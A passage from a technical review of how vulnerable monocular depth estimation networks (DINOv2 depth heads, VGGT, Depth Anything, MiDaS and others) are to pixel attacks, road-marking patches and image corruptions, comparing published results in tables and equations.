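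Extra parameters alone should do little to protect a depth network. An attacker needs only a usable gradient, and a theorem by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ties the size of that gradient to the number of input values and hardly at all to the architecture. Training on millions of varied scenes should make a network depend less on the quirks of one dataset, such as the near road at the bottom of almost every KITTI image, but an attack doesn't require such quirks. Higher accuracy may even make a network more vulnerable, since a more accurate network has to respond to finer cues. Zhang and colleagues found that the most accurate of their four encoders was also the most fragile.

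### A depth head on a frozen encoder

DINOv2 comes in four sizes: ViT-S with 21 million parameters, ViT-B with 85 million, ViT-L with 303 million and ViT-G with 1.1 billion. Its developers trained the largest on 142 million unlabeled images, then trained the smaller ones to imitate it. Because the four models share training data and the smaller three share a teacher, comparing them is fairer than most comparisons between depth networks.

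To get depth from DINOv2, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train only a small head. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, used the simplest kind. They took the tokens from the encoder's last layer, joined each one to the class token (a single vector that summarizes the whole image), enlarged the grid of tokens, and trained one linear layer to predict depth at every position. In simplified form, the depth at position $i$ is

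$$d_i = w_p \cdot z_i + w_c \cdot c + b$$

where $z_i$ holds the features at that position, $c$ is the class token, and $w_p$, $w_c$ and $b$ are the head's weights. The middle term is the same everywhere in the image, so an attacker who changes the class token can shift the whole depth map at once.

### Attacking depth and attacking features

Kowalczuk and colleagues ran two attacks on indoor images from NYU Depth v2. Both had a budget of 8 grey levels, a random start and 20 steps of 2 grey levels. DepthPGD maximizes the loss used to train the head. This is the square root of Eigen and colleagues' loss with $\lambda = 0.85$, plus a term that compares the gradients of log depth at several resolutions. The other attack, EmbedAttack, ignores depth and the head altogether. It looks for the image $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ within the budget that moves the encoder's patch features $f$ as far as possible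 from their clean values:

$$\max_{x^{\mathrm{adv}}} \; \lVert f(x) - f(x^{\mathrm{adv}}) \rVert_2$$

With ViT-S, DepthPGD raised RMSE from 0.49 to 2.60 metres, and EmbedAttack raised it to 1.54 metres. With ViT-B, DepthPGD raised RMSE from 0.46 to 2.74 metres, and EmbedAttack raised it to 1.29 metres.

The linear head may explain why the feature attack is weaker. If an attack changes the features at one position by $\Delta z$, the depth there changes by $w_p \cdot \Delta z$, so only the component of $\Delta z$ along $w_p$ affects it. DepthPGD pushes the features in that direction, while EmbedAttack maximizes the length of $\Delta z$, and much of the resulting change may lie in directions that don't affect depth. EmbedAttack also targets only the patch tokens for this task, so it does not deliberately use the class token.

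Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, proposed a useful measure for this gap. The relative efficiency of a feature attack is the damage it does to a task as a percentage of the damage from an attack designed for that task:

$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{E_{\mathrm{feature}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}}{E_{\mathrm{task}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

where $E$ is the score on the task. They did not test depth, but applying the formula to Kowalczuk and colleagues' results gives 50 percent for ViT-S and 36 percent for ViT-B. In segmentation, the feature attack did about as much damage as the specialized one. That is partly because both attacks reduced the segmentation score almost to zero, which hides any difference between them, whereas depth error still had room to grow.

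Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked the encoder's attention instead. Their loss multiplies each attention weight in the last layer by its value on the clean image and sums the products. Minimizing this loss moves attention away from the tokens that originally received most of it. They also tried a feature attack and a combination of the two. All three attacks used a budget of 8 grey levels and 250 iterations.

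On ViT-B, the attention attack gave an RMSE of 1.35 metres and the feature attack 1.07. Silva and colleagues conclude that depth estimation suffers more from disrupted attention because the task depends on spatial relations between pixels. The evidence for this is thin, because on ViT-S the two attacks gave similar errors of 1.50 and 1.44 metres, and Kowalczuk and colleagues' feature attack reached 1.54 with only 20 steps. Kowalczuk and colleagues' attack was also stronger on ViT-B, so Silva and colleagues' feature attack may have been poorly optimized.

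None of these attacks raised the error nearly as much as DepthPGD. Silva and colleagues list the same clean and DepthPGD errors as the 2024 benchmark, so those figures are not a second measurement. Ordinary PGD may still miss ways to redirect a transformer's attention. Testing this would require an attack that combines an attention loss with a depth loss, which Silva and colleagues did not try.

Fine-tuning that makes an encoder's features look much more robust can still leave it nearly as easy to attack through its depth head. Kowalczuk and colleagues used a method called DeACL to fine-tune a ViT-B from the original DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, so that its features for attacked images stayed close to its features for clean ones. This lowered the RMSE under EmbedAttack from 1.28 to 0.92 metres, but under DepthPGD only from 1.79 to 1.71, and it raised the clean error from 0.61 to 0.68. The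 test was somewhat harsh, since the fine-tuning used a budget of 4 grey levels and the attacks used 8.

### Does a larger encoder help?

In *Beyond Classification* (2025) and *Dithering Defense* (2026), Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues studied ways to clean an image before DINOv2 processes it. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* averages DINOv2's features over slightly shifted copies of the image. All three papers also include attacks on the encoder without a defence. The table lists these baselines alongside the earlier attacks, with RMSE in metres on NYU Depth v2 before and after each attack.

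| Source | What the attack targets | Budget (grey levels) | Steps | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | Depth, training loss | 8 | 20 | 0.49 → 2.60 | 0.46 → 2.74 | Not tested |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | Patch features | 8 | 20 | 0.49 → 1.54 | 0.46 → 1.29 | Not tested |
| Silva and colleagues | Attention | 8 | 250 | 0.49 → 1.50 | 0.46 → 1.35 | Not tested |
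| Silva and colleagues | Features | 8 | 250 | 0.49 → 1.44 | 0.46 → 1.07 | Not tested |
| Silva and colleagues | Attention and features | 8 | 250 | 0.49 → 1.46 | 0.46 → 1.34 | Not tested |
| Stochastic-resonance paper | Depth, L1 error | 8 | 10 | Not tested | 0.396 → 0.645 | 0.373 → 0.588 |
| Belousov and colleagues, both papers | Depth, RMSE | 3 | 50 | 0.55 → 6.41 | 0.47, not attacked | 0.42, not attacked |

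DepthPGD did slightly more damage to ViT-B than to ViT-S, raising RMSE by 2.28 metres compared with 2.11. All four feature and attention attacks did less damage to ViT-B, with RMSE rising 9 to 36 percent less than for ViT-S. This might be real robustness, but it could also be an effect of width, since ViT-B has 768 features per token and ViT-S has 384. If a feature attack pushed in a random direction, the share of its push along $w_p$ would shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of features, making it about 30 percent smaller for ViT-B. An attack that targets depth directly would not be affected.

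Only the stochastic-resonance paper attacked a depth network with a ViT-L encoder, and whether ViT-L degraded less than ViT-B depends on the metric. RMSE rose by 0.249 metres for ViT-B and 0.215 metres for ViT-L, but AbsRel rose by 0.068 for ViT-B and 0.070 for ViT-L. ViT-L had the lower error under attack on both metrics, mostly because its error was lower before the attack. Someone choosing an encoder for a product might still prefer ViT-L for its lower error under attack.

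These small differences are also hard to trust because the attack was so weak. With the same encoder size, dataset and budget, Kowalczuk and colleagues raised ViT-B's RMSE about nine times as much. The number of steps is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since 10 steps of 2 grey levels are enough for any pixel to reach the limit. The heads and losses also differ, but it is unclear why the gap is so large.

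At the other extreme, Belousov and colleagues reached 6.41 metres on ViT-S with less than half the budget. Their loss probably explains much of the difference. They maximized RMSE, while the loss in DepthPGD is largely insensitive to errors of overall scale. If every pixel is predicted at twice its true depth, the first term of that loss is only 39 percent as large as it would be if half the pixels were predicted at twice their true depth and the other half at half their true depth. The gradient term does not respond to the uniform error. Pushing a whole room away from the camera therefore adds relatively little to DepthPGD's loss, although it would raise RMSE a great deal.

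The class token offers an easy way to make such a change. Belousov and colleagues found that their depth attack reduced the cosine similarity between the token's clean and attacked values to 0.14, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the attack may have changed the class token as a side effect of changing other features.

An RMSE of 6.41 metres may be close to the worst possible. Heads trained on NYU usually limit depth to 10 metres, and predicting 10 metres everywhere in a room with an average depth of 3 metres gives an RMSE of about 7. An attack this strong would be useless for comparing encoder sizes, since every size could end up near the maximum error. A fair test would need a smaller perturbation budget, perhaps 0.5 to 2 grey levels.

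The damage also depends on the network receiving exactly the image the attacker computed. When Belousov and colleagues blurred the attacked images first, the RMSE was only 0.74 metres, compared with 0.68 for clean images with the same blur. Mirroring the attacked images left an RMSE of 2.12 metres. Another attack, SIA, averages its gradients over randomly resized, flipped and noisy copies of the image so that the perturbation survives such changes. It did less damage than the first attack to the undefended network, with an RMSE of 4.11 metres, but more after the blur, with an RMSE of 0.92. Blurring would probably work less well against an attacker who accounted for it. Belousov and colleagues tested an attack that anticipates their dithering step, which reduces the number of colour levels, but it did not include the blur in its gradient calculation.

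Evidence from other tasks also suggests that size gives little protection. The dithering paper compares ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L in image retrieval, where the encoder has to find photographs of the same building. Their clean scores were 84, 88 and 89 percent. PGD on the features, with a budget of 3 grey levels, reduced all three to 0.46 percent. In classification, Silva and colleagues report that PGD with a budget of 2 grey levels fooled ViT-B on 99.9 percent of images and ViT-L on 99.8 percent. Because the attacks succeeded almost completely on every model, these results would not reveal a modest benefit of size, but they rule out a large one at these budgets.

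In one test, larger encoders were also no better at handling image distortions that were not optimized to fool the network. Belousov and colleagues added heavy noise to clean images and then removed it with a diffusion model, which distorts the scene. This raised the depth error by 0.24 metres at all three encoder sizes.

Size might still affect how well a defence works, but the results conflict. In retrieval, reducing the image to three levels per colour with dithering restored the score under SIA to 72 percent for ViT-S, 83 for ViT-B and 89 for ViT-L. In depth estimation, averaging features over shifted copies removed 32.5 percent of the increase in RMSE for ViT-B but only 7 percent for ViT-L. With that defence, ViT-B had a slightly lower error than ViT-L, at 0.564 metres compared with 0.573.

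### More pretraining data

Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested the original DINO, which allows a rough comparison by pretraining data. DINO learned from the roughly 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, and DINOv2 from about a hundred times as many images. With ViT-B encoders and linear heads trained in the same way, the clean RMSE was 0.61 metres for DINO and 0.46 for DINOv2. Under DepthPGD, DINO had the lower error, at 1.79 metres compared with 2.74 for DINOv2.

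The encoder pretrained on far more data was more accurate but also easier to attack. This can't be attributed to the data alone, because DINOv2 also has a different training objective, uses smaller image patches and, in the ViT-B version, was trained to imitate a larger network. Still, the result does not support the idea that pretraining on more images protects depth estimates.

Pretraining without labels also seems to make little difference to adversarial vulnerability. Pulfer and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers which found that encoders pretrained without labels were more robust to ordinary image corruption. Other work they cite found that DINO's pretraining gave no advantage over supervised training against deliberate attacks.

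### Why a complete depth model may behave differently

Depth Anything V2 also starts from DINOv2, but the results above may not carry over to it, mainly because its developers trained the encoder for depth as well, rather than fitting a linear head to a frozen one. Leaving out the class token, the gradient of the depth at a point is $w_p^\top J$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the features respond to each pixel. Training a head on a frozen encoder can change only $w_p$, while full training also changes $J$. Full training could make the features less sensitive to irrelevant texture, but it could equally make them more sensitive to the fine cues that produce sharp depth maps, which an attacker could exploit.

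The heads also differ in which features they use. A linear head computes depth at each position from that position's token and the class token, while a DPT head also uses neighbouring positions and earlier layers. These extra inputs may smooth out some of the errors an attack introduces, but they also give the attacker more features to manipulate, such as fine detail in shallow layers that the last layer may have discarded.

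The training data also differs: Kowalczuk and colleagues' head learned depth only from NYU's indoor images, while Depth Anything V2's student models learned from 62 million varied photographs. NYU heads predict depth in metres within a fixed range, so a change of overall scale counts fully as error. For Depth Anything V2, realigning the attacked output would hide the same change. An RMSE of 6.41 metres for a linear head therefore doesn't imply a similar figure for Depth Anything V2, even under an equally strong attack.

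No published experiment seems to have attacked both a linear head and a fully trained depth model on the same encoder. The results for linear heads do show that DINOv2's features can change drastically when an image changes by a few grey levels. A depth model that starts from those features would keep this weakness unless depth training removed it, and the usual training losses are not designed to do so.

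### An attack on VGGT

*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) is the closest thing to a pixel attack on a complete foundation depth model. It attacks VGGT, a multi-view transformer that predicts depth, camera positions and a 3D point cloud. Like Depth Anything, VGGT builds on DINOv2 and has DPT heads. The attack uses a separate generator network that takes all the views of a scene and produces a perturbation for each in a single pass.

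The researchers trained the generator to make VGGT's predicted points collapse to the origin, by minimizing their average distance from it:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{1}{|\hat{P}|} \sum_{p \in \hat{P}} \lVert p \rVert_2$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the attacked point cloud. A further term keeps the altered images looking like the originals. The generator trained first on single photographs and then on groups of 2 to 10 frames from seven 3D datasets, which took about 20 days on one consumer graphics card.

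The table shows how far each method moved the point cloud, measured by Chamfer distance, which is based on the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. COCO is a dataset of ordinary photographs, and CO3D contains videos of objects.

| Perturbation | COCO, 1 view | CO3D, 1 view | CO3D, 25 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
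| PGD, 10 steps | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.91 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1.54 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Generator, one pass | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.05 |

The paper attributes a degree of robustness against simple perturbations to the size of models such as VGGT, but its own results hardly support this. Ten steps of PGD moved the COCO point clouds two and a half times as far as random noise did. The generator's advantage over PGD is mainly speed, as it took 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene compared with 25 to 200 seconds. It did only a little more damage than 20-step PGD, which did slightly better on one of the twelve combinations of dataset and number of views. However, the distance can hardly grow once the whole cloud has collapsed to a point, so the strongest attacks would produce similar distances anyway.

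The universal perturbation did no more damage than noise, while universal perturbations against convolutional depth networks on KITTI often raised RMSE by 70 percent or more. Large transformers may resist fixed patterns better, but the datasets or the attack could also explain the difference. KITTI's street scenes resemble each other far more than the scenes in these datasets do, which makes it easier for one pattern to work on all of them. The universal perturbation was also only a baseline for the new method, so the researchers had little reason to make it as strong as possible.

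Adding views did not protect VGGT, though the attacker could alter every view. The generator also damaged depth maps and camera positions, although its loss used only the 3D points. The paper attributes this to the encoder that all the outputs share. It shows the damage to depth only in example images, so there is no depth error to compare with the results for linear heads. The perturbations were also larger. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 8 grey levels per pixel value, compared with about 2.5 in Belousov and colleagues' attacks.

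### Models still without a direct test

Published white-box pixel attacks on the depth output of foundation models are hard to find for Depth Anything V2, Depth Anything 3, Metric3D, UniDepth, Depth Pro and Marigold, although some may exist. Researchers have tested road patches on Depth Anything and the patch on drone images on DPT-Hybrid, but a patch that covers part of a scene is a different test from a faint change to every pixel. The tests of depth heads also leave out ViT-G, the largest DINOv2 encoder and the basis of the largest Depth Anything V2 model.

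UniDepth and Depth Pro predict depth in metres and can estimate the camera's geometry from the image itself. An attacker might corrupt that estimate and so rescale a whole scene without changing its shape. Metric3D takes the camera's focal length as an input, so it is not exposed to this attack.

Marigold adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to estimate depth. It starts from random noise and refines it into a depth map over several steps. An attacker has to compute gradients through all those steps, and each run can start from different noise, so a simple attack might fail and make Marigold look more robust than it is.

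Belousov and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of randomness makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. They placed a diffusion model with heavy random noise in front of DINOv2 as a defence. Under most attacks, the depth error was then between 0.8 and 0.9 metres, close to the 0.79 metres for clean images. When the attacker ran PGD through the same noisy process, the error rose to 1.1 metres. Those PGD attacks used a new noise sample at each of 50 steps, and averaging the gradient over many samples per step would probably have made them stronger.

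## Robustness to scene changes compared with robustness to attack

Foundation depth models are considered robust because they work on scenes unlike those in their training data. "Robust" has only this meaning in the title of the MiDaS paper, *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*. A model that handles new scenes, fog or an odd camera angle may still be vulnerable to attack, and no published study appears to have tested both kinds of robustness on the same foundation models. The best model differs from one test of ordinary changes to another, which is one reason to doubt that any of these tests predicts the ranking under attack.

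### Three meanings of "robust"

Let $f$ be the network, $x$ an image, $y$ its true depth and $\Delta$ an error metric such as AbsRel. Average error, corruption error and worst-case error are then

$$E_{\mathrm{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\Delta(f(x), y), \qquad E_{\mathrm{corr}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\Delta(f(c(x)), y), \qquad E_{\mathrm{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \max_{|v_j| \le \epsilon} \Delta(f(x+v), y)$$

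The corruption $c$, such as fog, blur or noise, comes from a fixed list and does not depend on the network, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation $v$ for a particular network and image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) separated corruptions from worst-case perturbations for image classifiers.

Worst-case error is never lower than the average error under random noise within the same budget. This is not guaranteed for fog or snow, which can change pixels by far more than the few grey levels an attacker is allowed.

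A good average can hide bad failures even on unaltered images. *What the Averages Hide* counts an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels have a predicted depth within 25 percent of the true depth. MoGe-3, a recent metric model, has almost the same average threshold accuracy on KITTI and ETH3D (0.926 and 0.927), but fails on 0.3 percent of KITTI images and 5.5 percent of ETH3D images.

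### Random noise and a chosen perturbation of the same size

Suppose a network's estimate of a car's distance responds linearly to the image, so that a perturbation $v$ changes it by $w \cdot v$. If a coin flip sets each $v_j$ to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, the changes mostly cancel. Their variances add up to $\epsilon^2 \sum_j w_j^2$, so the typical shift is

$$\epsilon\,\lVert w \rVert_2 = \epsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j w_j^2}$$

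The attacker's best change, a single FGSM step, shifts the output by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ because the pixel contributions don't cancel. With $n$ pixel values, this shift is between 1 and $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical shift from a random change.

The ranking of two networks can therefore reverse between random changes and attacks. For example, on an image with four values, network A might have $w = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ and network B $w = (3, 0, 0, 0)$, in centimetres per grey level. Random changes of one grey level to each value typically shift A's estimate by 2 centimetres and B's by 3, so A looks more robust. Changes of the same size chosen by an attacker shift A's estimate by 4 centimetres and B's by 3.

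In the earlier example of a 640-by-192 image, every pixel value had equal weight, so the chosen change shifted the estimate $\sqrt{n}$, or about 607, times as far as a typical random change. If the estimate depended on a single value, both changes would shift it equally. Real networks lie between these extremes, and a noise test does not show where.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap in Monodepth2. Gradient-based attacks with a budget of 0.1 shifted the pasted car's estimated depth by more than 10 metres. The Square attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, shifted it by 0.92 metres after 5,000 queries. Gaussian blur was also less effective than the gradient-based attacks.

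### RoboDepth and corrupted images

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *RoboDepth*, built the first large corruption benchmark for depth. They applied 18 corruptions, including snow, motion blur, sensor noise and JPEG compression, at up to five levels of severity, and tested 42 networks. Their metrics combine AbsRel and threshold accuracy into one depth estimation error (DEE). For corruption $i$ at severity $l$, with $L$ levels,

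$$\mathrm{DEE} = \frac{\mathrm{AbsRel} - \delta_1 + 1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_l \mathrm{DEE}_{i,l}}{\sum_l \mathrm{DEE}^{\mathrm{base}}_{i,l}}, \qquad \mathrm{RR}_i = \frac{\sum_l (1 - \mathrm{DEE}_{i,l})}{L\,(1 - \mathrm{DEE}_{\mathrm{clean}})}$$

The corruption error, CE, compares a network with a baseline. The resilience rate, RR, is the share of its own clean accuracy that a network keeps. The two measures can rank networks differently. SimIPU without pretrained weights had twice the corruption error of the indoor baseline, AdaBins, but a higher resilience rate, 92.5 percent compared with 85.8, because its clean accuracy was already low.

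Kong and colleagues concluded that self-supervised networks are less sensitive than supervised ones to lighting changes and motion blur. But all 32 self-supervised networks were trained and tested on street scenes from KITTI, and all ten supervised ones on indoor scenes from NYU, so the scenes could explain the difference. They also found that transformers generally withstood corruption better than convolutional networks, and that larger networks were not more robust.

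The supervised transformer DepthFormer had 40 percent less corruption error when pretrained on ImageNet-22k than on the smaller ImageNet-1k. In the only comparison by pretraining data under pixel attack, which is a rough one, a depth head on DINOv2 ended with a higher error than one on the original DINO, even though DINOv2 was pretrained on more data.

*The RoboDepth Challenge* (Kong, Niu and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that followed. Its rules barred training on extra data or on any of the 18 corruptions. In the self-supervised track, the Monodepth2 baseline had an AbsRel of 0.221 on corrupted images, and the winner reached 0.121. The winning team trained on random mixtures of other image distortions and penalized the network when its depth maps for the clean and distorted images differed. With the architecture unchanged, the distortions alone lowered AbsRel from 0.170 to 0.146,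 and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.121. Training on random distortions thus gives good protection against other random distortions. The leaderboards do not include a white-box attack, so they don't show how the winners would have fared against one.

### Nine foundation models on altered scenes

Nugent and colleagues changed the scene instead of the image. They used Infinigen, a program that generates 3D scenes, to build 38 scenes around a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. They then applied 12 kinds of change, one at a time, to produce 13,693 variations whose true depth is known exactly. The table shows averages in AbsRel, measured on the object alone. Average error and accuracy instability cover 11 of the 12 kinds of change, while self-inconsistency covers only five: camera roll, new materials on the object, new materials throughout the scene, lighting and object resizing. Errors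 are in percent, and lower is better in every column.

| Model | Average error | Accuracy instability | Self-inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 1.24 | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| UniDepthV2 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 1.40 |
| MoGe | 1.46 | 0.31 | 1.40 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 1.69 | 0.29 | Not computed |
| Metric3D V2 | 1.70 | 0.29 | 1.72 |
| Depth Anything V1 | 1.88 | 0.32 | Not computed |
| Marigold | 2.17 | 0.40 | Not computed |
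| MiDaS | 2.25 | 0.40 | Not computed |
| ZoeDepth | 2.42 | 0.41 | 2.86 |

Depth Pro is the most accurate but only fourth in stability. For instance, when the camera rolled about its viewing axis, Depth Pro's average error was about the same as UniDepthV2's, but its instability was 0.50, compared with 0.32 for UniDepthV2. In one rolled image, it predicted that the middle of a fish was nearer than the head, although the head was nearest.

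Changes to the camera were the hardest. Averaged over the nine models, instability was highest (0.55) for the dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while the focal length changes to keep the object the same size in the picture. It was 0.42 for camera roll, 0.40 for bending or opening the object, 0.37 for new materials throughout the scene, and 0.35 for a cage of bars in front of the object. It was only 0.18 for lighting changes, even with strong shadows, and the same for resizing the object. Depth Anything V2 was the most stable model under new materials, and Nugent and colleagues suggest this may be due to its training on millions of photographs labelled by a teacher model.

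The stability ranking depends on how predictions are aligned. The table uses a fitted scale and shift. Nugent and colleagues report results with only a fitted scale for five models, and Depth Pro then becomes the most stable at 0.87, ahead of MoGe at 0.90 and UniDepthV2 at 1.05.

Stability is also not always desirable. When Nugent and colleagues added an unusual bump to a desk, Depth Pro detected it but got its size slightly wrong, while UniDepthV2 predicted a nearly flat desk. A network that relies on what desks usually look like will be stable under many changes, and perhaps harder to attack, but will also miss real obstacles.

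Nugent and colleagues write that an insufficiently robust model is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but they did not attack any of the nine models. Their scores measure distortions of an object's shape, not errors in its overall distance, which matter most in attacks on cars. They fitted each prediction to the true depth using only the object's own pixels, so if a model placed a whole chair at twice its real distance, the fit would remove the error. Their scenes also do not include streets.

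Ordinary scene content affects scale errors. *What the Averages Hide* compares photographs of the same tables with and without objects on them. Adding objects reduced the average scale error for 10 of 11 metric models, probably because a bare table has little of known size to judge scale by.

### Searching for the worst camera pose

A student project at Carnegie Mellon University came closer to an attack by searching 3D scenes for virtual camera poses (positions and angles) at which depth models failed. Random poses alone lowered performance by up to 25 percent. Following the gradient of the error with respect to the pose found worse failures in less time than random sampling or CMA-ES, a gradient-free search method. Depth Anything V2 had higher threshold accuracy and lower AbsRel than MiDaS at the poses the search found.

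This is a student project with known technical problems, and its ranking is only suggestive. The camera sometimes passed through walls or furniture, causing large spikes in error unrelated to the model's robustness. Repeated searches from the same starting point gave different results even with a fixed random seed. Depth Anything V2 is also more accurate than MiDaS on ordinary views, so a lower error at bad poses does not prove that it is less sensitive to them. The students credit synthetic training data and teacher labels for its better result, but the two models differ in many other ways.

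The order agrees with Nugent and colleagues' results, in which Depth Anything V2 beat MiDaS on error and stability. But a camera pose has only six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. In the linear example, a chosen change to six numbers does at most $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, times the typical damage of a random one, compared with 607 times for the image above. Real models do not respond linearly to pose, so a search can still find rare failures that random sampling misses. Still, resistance to bad poses is weak evidence of resistance to changes in hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

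### Whether one ranking predicts another

Whether Depth Pro or Depth Anything V2 performs better depends on the test. The table shows Nugent and colleagues' averages alongside the results on street images that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenDepth*. All figures are AbsRel in percent.

| Test | Depth Pro | Depth Anything V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural scenes, object only | 1.24 | 1.69 |
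| KITTI, clean | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| KITTI, artificial snow | 19.7 | 11.5 |
| KITTI, artificial motion blur | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| Real rain | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| Real night, nuScenes | 21.8 | 20.0 |

Sun, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything at Any Condition*, found the same weakness to artificial snow and blur. On DA-2K, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify the nearer of two points, blur lowered Depth Pro's accuracy from 0.947 to 0.772 and Depth Anything V2's from 0.952 to 0.862. Both papers list a small ViT-S encoder for Depth Pro, but *What the Averages Hide*, which took the encoders from code and weight files, lists a ViT-L. If that is right, the smaller model, Depth Anything V2, withstood these corruptions better.

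MoGe's standing changes even more. It came third for accuracy on the procedural scenes, but *OpenDepth* reports an AbsRel of 24.4 percent for it in real fog, compared with 10.3 percent for Depth Anything V2. Its error is probably higher because the evaluation aligned every prediction in disparity, which MoGe does not output.

Few networks have been scored under both corruption and pixel attack, but Monodepth2 and DepthHints have. DepthHints' depth estimates changed less under most of Cheng and colleagues' attacks, and in RoboDepth its corruption error was 111 percent of the baseline's, compared with 118 percent for the stereo-trained Monodepth2. Without ImageNet weights, however, DepthHints did worse, at 142 percent compared with 129 percent for Monodepth2. With only two networks, the rankings under attack and corruption would also match by chance half the time.

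Separate studies tested foundation encoders under common perturbations and under attack. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) used a depth head on the largest DINOv2 encoder, ViT-G, while the published pixel attacks on such heads used smaller encoders. Under common perturbations, depth error rose roughly in line with how far apart the perturbed images' features spread. That link is weaker under attack, since Kowalczuk and colleagues' feature attack moved the features as far as it could but did much less damage than an attack aimed at depth.

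The same contrast appears in defences. *OpenDepth* trains a network to give similar features for clean and degraded images, and this cut the network's AbsRel at night from 16.6 to 14.8 percent. Kowalczuk and colleagues used a similar principle to fine-tune against attacks, but this barely lowered the error under a depth attack.

Optical flow networks, which estimate how each pixel moves between two frames, can withstand most common corruptions and still be vulnerable to attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) reports that all the networks tested withstood most common corruptions, with exceptions such as snow and noise, but that faint iterative attacks completely distorted the same networks' output.

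Work on classifiers suggests that defences against attacks are more likely to protect against corruptions than vice versa. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that training on attacked images substantially improved accuracy on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had bypassed still gave substantial protection against common perturbations.

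For the related tasks of stereo matching and segmentation, *DispBench* (2025) and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), respectively, cover both attacks and corruptions. For monocular depth, Nugent and colleagues' scenes would be a convenient starting point because their code is public and the true depth is exact. Testing the nine models with PGD would require one change to the scoring, so that scale and shift are fitted on the unaltered scene and then kept fixed. With only nine models, the rank correlation between the scene-change and PGD results would have to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

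## Patches and other physical attacks tried on all three kinds of network

Only one published study appears to have run the same white-box patch attack on self-supervised, supervised and foundation depth networks. *Beware of Road Markings* attacked eight networks with patches that look like road markings. The average effect differed much less between the three kinds than between networks of the same kind. Most later studies of physical attacks tested only one or two kinds. In two studies, Depth Anything's output shifted less than that of three self-supervised networks, but its output format may explain some or all of the difference.

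### Why the attackers chose the road

Liu and colleagues first looked for the parts of an image that most affect an object's predicted depth. For each pixel $j$ they computed

$$S_j = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{c \in \{R,G,B\}} \left| \frac{\partial\, \bar f_O(x)}{\partial x_{j,c}} \right|$$

where $\bar f_O(x)$ is the network's average output over the object and $x_{j,c}$ is the value of color channel $c$. Summed over the image, $S$ is a third of the gradient's L1 norm, so the map shows where a small perturbation has the most effect.

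In all eight networks, the road near the object stood out. Liu and colleagues attribute this to perspective, since a road's edges converge toward the vanishing point and its constant width gives a scale for judging the size of anything on it. This agrees with van Dijk and de Croon's finding that MonoDepth locates a car by where it meets the ground. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) made similar maps for Monodepth2 in *π-Jack* and found that other regions matter too. For a car, the road and a roadside building mattered most, and for a road sign, the sidewalk and distant trees did.

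Liu and colleagues don't report the road's share of the total gradient, which could show whether networks trained only on KITTI depend on the road more than foundation models trained on varied photographs do. They tested other patch positions only on Monodepth2. Patches of similar size above or beside the obstacle gave an MRSR (the relative change in the object's predicted depth) of 0.21 to 0.51, compared with 1.87 to 3.16 for patches on the road.

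### One road patch against eight networks

Liu and colleagues tested their patches in 100 street scenes from KITTI. They pasted a car, a pedestrian or a roadblock into each scene, about 12 metres away. The patch, as wide as the lane and about 4.5 metres long, lay on the road directly in front of the obstacle. They optimized the patches with 90 obstacle pictures and tested them with 60 others.

One part of the attack's objective rewards any increase in the obstacle's predicted distance, with extra weight on pixels that have moved less than average, so that the whole obstacle recedes together. The other part keeps the patch looking like a road marking and the predicted depth of the road beneath it unchanged.

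The table shows MRSR for each type of obstacle. The affected share is the fraction of the obstacle's pixels whose output rose by more than 14 percent.

| Network | Kind | Pedestrians | Cars | Roadblocks | Average MRSR | Affected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthHints | Self-supervised | 1.319 | 0.941 | 1.108 | 1.123 | 0.944 |
| Monodepth2 | Self-supervised | 2.431 | 1.868 | 3.157 | 2.485 | 0.976 |
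| ManyDepth | Self-supervised | 0.977 | 0.583 | 1.211 | 0.924 | 0.942 |
| AdaBins | Supervised | 2.151 | 1.008 | 2.334 | 1.831 | 0.999 |
| GLPN | Supervised | 0.649 | 0.245 | 0.300 | 0.398 | 0.839 |
| MiDaS | Foundation | 0.329 | 0.240 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.833 |
| Depth Anything | Foundation | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.973 |
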